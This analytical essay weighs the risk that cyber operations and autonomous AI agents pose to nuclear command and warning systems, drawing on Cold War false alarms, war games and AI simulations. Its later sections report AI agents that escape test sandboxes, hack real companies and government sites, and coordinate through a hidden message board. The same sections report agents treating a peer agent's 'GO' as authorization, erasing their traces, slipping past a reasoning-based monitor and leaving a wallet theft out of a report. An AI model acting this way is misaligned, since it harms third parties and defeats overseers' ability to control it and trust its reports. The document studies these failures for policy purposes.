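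Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and several higher command centers would have assessed it too. Soviet leaders would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but launches nothing. Procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

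Podvig's argument rests on how the system was supposed to work. He acknowledges that documents on Soviet incidents are virtually nonexistent, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The procedure may also have changed. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning the preferred option, but he thinks a move toward it would certainly make false alarms more dangerous.

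Podvig also describes two less familiar Soviet errors. In January 1978, a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The programme showed an attack from China, and the warning reached the General Staff before a higher headquarters cancelled it, seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This offers some reassurance about forged commands, although a skilfully forged launch order might be harder to recognise than this garbled alert.

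In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached them. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Podvig finds no disinterested source who confirms this, and he finds some evidence that officials only demonstrated the device to him a day later.

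### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. Unlike the earlier warning failures, this was a failure of control. Marc Ambinder reported it in *The Atlantic* a few days later. The Air Force confirmed it and said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles if necessary.

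In the most alarming account, a 2017 article for *The New York Times*, Bruce Blair wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles or known whether someone else was trying to, and that officials thought hackers might have got in. Investigators traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card. This is the closest public case to the defender's problem, because officials suspected an intrusion and had to rule it out while part of the force was out of contact. They succeeded, but in peacetime and with most of the American arsenal unaffected.

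President Obama then ordered a wider search for similar weaknesses. Blair reported that the search found a flaw that might have let hackers disable Minuteman missiles for days or weeks.

### Flaws that investigators found first

American officials have worried about hackers in nuclear systems since at least 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into NORAD's computer. His questions about the film led to the Pentagon's first study of its own vulnerability to cyber attack, according to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*.

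The most serious flaw in the public record involved a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Blair wrote that in the 1990s the Pentagon found a weakness that could have let outsiders take control of the transmitter. In response, the Navy changed its procedures to require crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source before acting on it.

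Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer, and the National Security Archive (2019) calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. He was also campaigning to take missiles off high alert, and he attributed the submarine story to military officials he did not name. The story is best read as a credible second-hand report. Blair did not claim that anyone had exploited the weakness, and anyone who tried would still have faced the two-person rule and the sealed codes aboard the submarines.

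The main concern in later official reviews was how little had been tested. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that most parts of the nuclear command system had never been assessed end to end against the most capable cyber attackers. That year, General Robert Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, told senators he was confident in American nuclear command and control, but said he did not know whether Russia and China could prevent a cyber attack from launching one of their missiles.

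### Operations against nuclear command and missiles

Canopy Wing was a reported American programme of the 1980s to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications in wartime. Most of what is public comes from the former CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, who drew on the recollections of East German intelligence officers. By his account, the plans included blocking communications and feeding false orders into them. James Hall, an American soldier spying for East German intelligence, gave it documents about the programme, and Moscow could then look for the weakness and fix it. The risk of such leaks is one reason states keep these operations secret even from their allies.

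The East German officers found the Canopy Wing plans frightening. No public account links the discovery to a Soviet nuclear alert, but this is little evidence of how Moscow would have reacted to finding the operation under way in its own network. Moscow learned of Canopy Wing from a stolen document that described the American plans, whereas a defender who finds unknown code has no document explaining what it is for.

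The other case is North Korea. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests in 2014. Many launches then failed, including most tests of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. It is unclear how many of these failures the attacks caused. New missiles often fail anyway, and the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that other North Korean missiles were flying successfully in the same years. In July 2017, North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile.

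If the reports are accurate, sabotage targeted North Korea's missile programme for years, and the nuclear-armed state did not retaliate in any way that the public could connect to it. But the targets were test flights, and losing them did not threaten the country's immediate ability to retaliate. North Korea's leaders may also have blamed their own engineers. A North Korean law adopted since then, in 2022, allows a nuclear strike if the leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is near, and provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system.

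### Why most cyber operations have not led to war

These cases are worrying, but rivals have a long record of answering cyber operations mildly or ignoring them. Lonergan and Lonergan find that states seldom respond to a cyber operation with anything more severe, and that their responses tend to be limited and slow. Leaders sometimes choose a cyber operation to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. In May 2019, Israel did respond with force when it bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

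*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* cites studies of large sets of incidents, of cyber operations during conventional wars and of public opinion, none of which links these operations to more violent crises. Most work on nuclear forces reaches the opposite conclusion, but according to the article, far too much of it rests on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react.

NotPetya is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects cyberattacks to cause escalation. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even hit firms in Russia. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. It did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, when it promised consequences. Sanctions followed, as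 did criminal charges against Russian officers in 2020.

NotPetya's damage was visible and mostly commercial, and no government thought it would lose its ability to defend itself if it spent eight months establishing who was responsible. The attack is therefore strong evidence that cost alone does not provoke a military response, but only weak evidence of how a government would respond to an intrusion into a warning network. It also shows that code can spread far beyond its intended target.

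The article in the *Texas National Security Review* suggests that the design of a network may explain when restraint fails. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them, like the internet, can lose a few nodes without much harm. A network that depends on a few large hubs is more efficient and easier to control, but an attack on one hub can bring much of it down, which gives an enemy a reason to strike first. Entanglement reduces the temptation to strike first but raises the risk of a mistake. According to the article, attacks that undermine trust in data are the most dangerous. Nobody has tested these hypotheses against a real nuclear crisis.

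### How far the record can be trusted

The absence of a launch is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of the four serious American conferences of 1979 and 1980 had the same independent chance of ending in a launch, that chance could have been as high as 53% and all four would still have ended safely one time in 20. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 2% for each of the 147 lesser conferences. It gives no ceiling for intrusions into NC3 during an acute crisis, because there are no public cases to count.

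The documents show in detail why the officers did not believe their screens, so nobody thinks the true figure was anywhere near 53%. The count adds little to this evidence, and it is biased because a false alarm that had led to nuclear war would not be recorded as a near miss.

Most of these alarms came when no one was expecting an attack within the hour, which gave officers a reason to doubt them. Petrov thought a strike out of the blue was implausible, but he could not have reasoned that way in the middle of a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. He adds that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid asking whether the whole system was badly designed.

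An unknown number of other cases remain secret. Brown advised Carter to fix the warning computers "with a minimum of publicity", and the public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false events had not stopped. Some of the hidden cases may be closer calls than any on record, but others may be intrusions that a government found in its nuclear networks and dealt with quietly, which would support the view that such discoveries are survivable.

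There is firmer evidence about what stopped the American alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers checked the false display against data from satellites and radars that the fault had not affected. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make that comparison, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. An intruder who had also reached the sensors would remove that safeguard. Hart and Goldwater noted that the officers had spotted the bad data quickly, but that an air of confusion followed while they searched for its source. The senators were unsure whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began in the same way.

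## What war games and simulations show

Researchers can't experiment on a real nuclear crisis, so they put people in an invented one and record what they decide. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told The Record that her war games look more like a National Security Council meeting than a table of miniature tanks. Four to six people take roles such as head of state and argue over what to do. In one of her games, players had to decide whether to attack an enemy's NC3 and how to cope with a weakness in their own.

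### A game about hacking nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analyses the decisions of 580 people who played this game in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Some played at the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories (which works on US nuclear weapons) or universities such as MIT and Stanford. Others played in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, or online. About 71% were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts and 15% as cyber experts.

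Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional state whose neighbour, an equally strong nuclear power, claims one of its border regions. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt there, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. In the second, the neighbour has invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and is considering a nuclear strike. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, explained its aims and marked which of 16 listed actions it would take. The two scenarios took about three hours in total. There was no opposing team, and the organizers did not work out the consequences of each plan.

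The teams differed only in their cyber position, which the organizers assigned at random. Some learned that they had an exploit, a way of breaking into a system, that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They did not know how long the effect would last, and the neighbour might eventually trace the attack to them. Others had a vulnerability. Their intelligence services reported that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against their own NC3, and it was unclear how to fix the problem. The rest had both an exploit and a vulnerability, or neither.

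| What the team had | Raised nuclear alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, eight or nine of about 95 teams (9%) did, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance of this result would be less than 1 in 200. The gap between 21% and 11% is only two or three teams and could easily be due to chance.

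In the second scenario, 81% of teams raised the nuclear alert, up from 33% in the first. Almost 90% of the teams with exploits did so, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to.

The researchers give no such figure for teams that delegated launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to a machine. The list of actions, which *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reproduces, had no box for either measure. The researchers found both in the teams' written plans and say that many teams with a vulnerability chose one of them.

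### Which fears the results support

The teams with only a vulnerability were the most cautious, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing control of their weapons pushed leaders to strike first. Among players in those teams, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, which made a nuclear exchange seem too risky. No team's plan gave fear for its own NC3 as a reason for nuclear use. Most players in one team said in the survey that the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use, but that team also had an exploit.

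The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned not to use it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had predicted something similar. They argued that an exploit that may stop working at any moment gives its holder a reason to attack in other ways while it lasts.

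Many players chose the exploit because they thought it less escalatory than the alternatives. It was covert, and the enemy might never prove who had done it. But the enemy would have had good reason to be more alarmed than these players assumed. Based on the published percentages, about 55 teams attacked the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario, and roughly a third of those teams also planned to hit its nuclear forces by other means. This suggests that a government could reasonably treat such an attack as preparation for something worse, although the estimate is rough and concerns sabotage during an invasion, not spying.

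Fear of retaliation in kind held some teams back in the first scenario. Among teams that had an exploit against their opponent's NC3 but no vulnerability in their own, 45% used the exploit, about twice the rate among teams that had both. This difference had disappeared by the second scenario. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a norm against attacking NC3 may be hard to reach.

Vulnerabilities in their NC3 led some teams to give up part of their control over their own weapons, to make sure they could still retaliate. One planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, would retaliate automatically if it suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Another gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and told its neighbour that it had done so. Under the second plan, a cyber agent that broke a critical NC3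 link could set off a nuclear war without any national leader deciding to start one.

### What the game could not test

The players never had to work out what an intruder wanted, which is the central problem in the case for an exclusion commitment. Their intelligence services told them what the enemy's exploit would do, and they had no opponent who could misinterpret their moves. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a known vulnerability leads directly to a nuclear first strike, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a government discovers an intruder it does not understand.

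The exploit was also far more powerful than anything a state is likely to have. Acton expects a "pause button" at most. The researchers agree that such a capability is improbable. They exaggerated it on purpose so that, if players still did not react, they could be confident that weaker tools would not matter either. This approach works well for the finding on fear, because even teams told that the enemy could probably switch off their nuclear weapons never used them unless they also had an exploit of their own.

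The same choice weakens the findings on boldness. Schneider and colleagues call the players overconfident, but the players had read that the exploit had "a high probability of success" and could reasonably believe it. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30% of the teams without an exploit planned to attack the neighbour's NC3, although the organizers had told them they had no access. But every team's list of actions included "cyber attack on nuclear C3", so some may have taken the option as an invitation. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch it, despite having no known way to do so.

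It is hard to say how the lack of real stakes skews the results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that war games make players more biased toward action than they would be in reality. That would inflate the use of exploits. But nobody in the game was exhausted or frightened for their family, and teams had far longer to talk than a US president would have after a missile warning. Calm discussion probably made nuclear use rarer than it would be in some real crises.

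The group setting may have had the same effect. One player who pushed to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached", which a real US cabinet has no power to do.

The two states were also equal, so the game left out a weaker state's fear of being disarmed. Asked how an unequal rival would have changed their plans, at least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations, whether the rival was stronger or weaker.

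The game still has some value as evidence. Unlike most war games, it held everything constant except the cyber position, repeated the crisis with many teams, and engaged its players. In the online version, 97.5% of participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of people who read the same material in a survey. But a human cabinet decided on every attack, and the sessions ended in 2020, so the results do not cover an AI agent that enters NC3 without anyone choosing to send it there.

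### How the public judges cyber attacks

Players' belief that hacking is a milder act has some support in public opinion. Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested it in a survey experiment, published in full in 2019, that is probably the best-known study of the question. According to their article for Good Authority, almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market each read about an attack on US infrastructure. The target was a power plant, according to slides from NSI (2018). The story had nine versions, which varied the means of attack (hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the result (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout).

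When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if the attackers had used hacking, 55% if they had used conventional weapons and 62% if they had used a nuclear weapon. The death toll was the same in each case, so support differed because of the means of attack.

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people struggled to imagine a cyber attack on that scale, or found it less frightening because there were no bombs and no obvious culprit. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, consider the cause unclear, since other research finds that people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism. In an experiment that Leal and Musgrave describe in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Americans preferred to answer a cyber attack with another cyber attack, but became willing to escalate as damage and deaths increased.

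The 42% figure is well below the figure for a conventional attack, but it still means that about two in five respondents would bomb a country in response to a cyberattack. This result does not transfer easily to NC3. The public would know about an attack on a power plant and have days to form a view, whereas an intrusion into a warning network would probably stay secret. The few officials who knew about it would be worrying about losing their ability to retaliate, a harm the survey did not include.

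### Newer games on cyber operations and AI

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) studies whether threats can stop a cyber attack, using a game called Tantalus that 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Players choose an action, hear any threats from the other players, and may then change their choice. Researchers can therefore see when a player planned an attack and then dropped it, which nobody can normally observe in real life.

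Players planning a cyber attack abandoned it about as often as those planning a conventional one. But players facing a possible cyber attack made threats much less often, as if they thought hacking would happen whatever they did. Nuclear threats changed more players' minds than cyber threats did.

In Schneider's second scenario, by contrast, 92% of vulnerable teams used their exploit. The two games differed in how they presented the threat of retaliation. Schneider's teams knew that the enemy could hit back at their NC3, but the enemy never said it would do so in response to a cyber attack. Players in Tantalus heard an explicit threat before they acted. Stating plainly that NC3 is off limits, and what will follow an intrusion, may therefore deter a rival more effectively than leaving it to work this out. However, Booth and Reddie do not report a separate result for attacks on NC3.

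In April 2026, the US Army held an exercise at the Pentagon with executives from 14 technology companies on how freely AI agents should be allowed to defend military networks. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against those networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, and suggested that the appetite for risk might be different in a conflict. Although the exercise was a discussion of defence rather than an experiment, it shows officials considering looser human control in wartime, when a mistake involving NC3 would be most dangerous.

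Other exercises have covered parts of the subject. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomized crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI across its security agencies, as CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* explains. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* mentions a tabletop exercise on AI inside nuclear command systems and calls for more games designed as experiments. No published game appears to have combined these parts by having a team discover an autonomous agent in its NC3 and decide what the discovery means.

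### Language models as national leaders

In a growing body of research, AI systems play the leaders themselves. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five models escalated to some degree, even from a neutral starting point and with peaceful options available, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Arms races developed and, in rare cases, ended in nuclear use.

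In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests, 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

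One of the models, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one.

The newest study's results are less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what to do in 151 situations written by experts, half of them crises that might escalate. They varied the countries and wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers. Threats were more common, and between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

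Much of the contrast probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent and had a long memory of its broken promises, whereas Jensen's models gave only one piece of advice. League and Dawson saw a similar contrast within a single game. Their AI players twice defused a border crisis, but when the researchers gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. The researchers do not know which feature matters most, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

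Details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

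These simulations are most relevant to AI advisers. If officials who had found an intruder in their NC3 asked a language model whether to raise the alert level, the model's instability would be a serious problem. The simulations are much less informative about cyber agents, which carry out technical tasks inside a network, such as copying files or disabling an air-defence radar, rather than choosing between diplomacy and war. The danger is that an agent will stray into a warning system while doing its task. A model that refused every nuclear strike in a simulation could still do this, because nothing in its task would look like a decision about nuclear weapons.

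Two of the results might still apply to cyber agents. Models behaved more aggressively when they had a goal to reach or a deadline to meet, and a military cyber agent would normally have both. They also gave different answers to the same question, so an agent that stayed out of a forbidden network in one trial might not do so in the next. Only tests with working tools and realistic networks can show whether either pattern holds for hacking.

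## How autonomous cyber agents have behaved in practice

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude, the company's AI model, as an agent in a spying campaign until Anthropic found and stopped them. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including government bodies and technology, finance and chemical companies, according to the security news site SecureWorld (2025). Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers broke into only a small number of the organizations, as Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

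People chose these targets, so the campaign is no evidence that agents stray. It matters because agents could let a state run more operations. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle pursue five to ten times as many targets. This supports the expectation that AI will make intrusions unrelated to a first strike more common. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the remaining human decisions may be the slowest part.

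In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the United States also promised to adopt agentic AI for network defence and disruption. Disruption usually means acting against an adversary's systems, which is the kind of operation an exclusion commitment would limit.

### What the agents can do

ExploitGym is a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of them, according to figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), though the models may have obtained some of those answers by cheating. No model had produced a correct answer for the other 198, some of which may be unsolvable.

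Single tasks do not show whether a model can keep an operation going. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on simulated networks that take many steps to get through. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex operations over long periods. Both measures predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

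In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, as The Record reported.

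No public account connects these weaknesses with NC3. The agency's advice may well apply to nuclear networks, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which algorithms are affected. The announcement is evidence of what models can discover under their developers' supervision. It does not involve an agent leaving its assigned target.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test several models, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The test computers were supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, found previously unknown flaws in a supporting service and used them to get out of the test environment.

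The agents went looking for the answers to the test. On 9 July, one took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and found nothing useful. Two days later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By 12 July they had administrator-level control over several groups of its servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test material into a public dataset. From 13 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters.

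OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped an AI agent in its systems, and had announced this on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July. For at least four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own. If OpenAI had denied responsibility during that time, it would have been wrong without knowing it. A government whose agent had entered a rival's warning network could make the same mistake.

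Earlier signs had appeared during training. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know how important the notes were. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without understanding it and resumed testing. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

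Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, later found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story of 9 September 2026, notes that METR had only partial access to OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check their method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores. An investigator would have had little chance of inferring this purpose from the choice of target.

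In one exchange, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's servers paused after noting that its instructions did not cover a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead, although no human had approved anything. Other agents declined to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

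The agents in this episode came close to meeting the definition of a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. They found unknown flaws, coordinated many copies of themselves and kept their operation going for more than a week. But Hugging Face is far easier to reach than a missile-warning network, and its defenders caught the agents. Hobbhahn, an outside researcher interviewed by Scientific American, argued that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company.

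OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its isolation of test computers. But agents escaped again on a weekend in September, and the company paused training a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases of Claude breaking into real organizations, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two victims the company had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

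The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

All four cases began with a similar exercise, in which Anthropic asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organization's computers and told it that it had no internet access. But a set-up error had left the connection open, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to escape from anything.

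| Model | Where it went | What happened | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Other organizations' systems | It broke in after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has published few details |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as its fictional target | It copied user data in bulk and deleted records | No, in any of four runs |
| Mythos 5 | A public software library, then a security company | Malicious software that it published ran on 15 real systems, and it used stolen credentials to enter the company's database | No |
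| Internal research model | An unrelated company, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | It broke into an application | Yes, after concluding that the company was real |

Mythos 5 was trying to attack a fictional firm, but the real security company's automated scanner picked up the malicious software during the hour or so that it was available. An agent attacking a conventional target could reach a nuclear contractor in the same way, without the agent or its operator knowing that the contractor existed.

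At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Claude had been wrong about its situation and, in its written reasoning, repeatedly described real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after weeks of further analysis, and now also blames two faults in the models: recklessness, and biased reasoning that favours whatever interpretation allows the task to continue.

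The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments in which Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the information it received. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

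Opus 4.7 is a more encouraging case. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had listed which systems were in scope. An explicit ban on entering NC3 networks might therefore restrain some agents, provided they can recognise one.

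The six runs in the first three cases are about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. This rate is weak evidence of how well the models behave, because few of the reviewed runs may have combined an open connection with a task that led the model outside the permitted systems. Anthropic later recreated those conditions in a simulation where the model could solve the task only by leaving the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

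Those rates may be too high, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly treated at least some of what they encountered as fake. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

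Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews records afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts to compromise real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, Mythos 5 in one case looked up the maintainers of a real software project, created fake online identities and pressed one of the maintainers to approve a malicious change. The institute had not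 expected behaviour this severe.

### Break-ins during ordinary tasks

In all of these tests, the developers or testers had asked the models to hack something. The New York Times reported on 23 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into websites while collecting data. According to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which quotes the story, the agents turned to hacking when they had trouble getting the information by normal means. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) lists the dates and results of the four incidents, which came before the Hugging Face break-in.

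| Date in 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | The attempt apparently failed |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public source of employment and education data | The attempt apparently failed |
| 18 June | Statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | The agent obtained spending totals and some non-public files |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Officials say the agent obtained no private information |

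Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight, identified three of the four, and OpenAI confirmed them all. OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, a delay that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised at the United Nations. Australia opened a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Officials had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

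Transluce later found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and several state governments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Attribution was incomplete even though the targets were public websites and the researchers were not working under the pressure of a crisis.

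Asymmetric Security, a security start-up, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data between March and September, including the FBI's crime statistics site. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that most of the data was public, but that the agents had also tried to erase records of their activity. In October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that models looking up public data had broken into live systems and copied non-public records. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

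Most of these intrusions did little damage, and many attempts failed. But they are more troubling for NC3 than the Hugging Face case in one respect, because a state could not prevent similar intrusions by restricting only the agents it builds for cyber attack. An agent that gathers open information about missile bases for an intelligence service would meet many more barriers than one that gathers health statistics, and it might also try to break in.

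### Tests of whether agents stay within limits

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of how the model behaved in internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

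The decision shows that a developer can detect such a fault before release and accept a delay because of it, but a military at war might be unwilling to wait.

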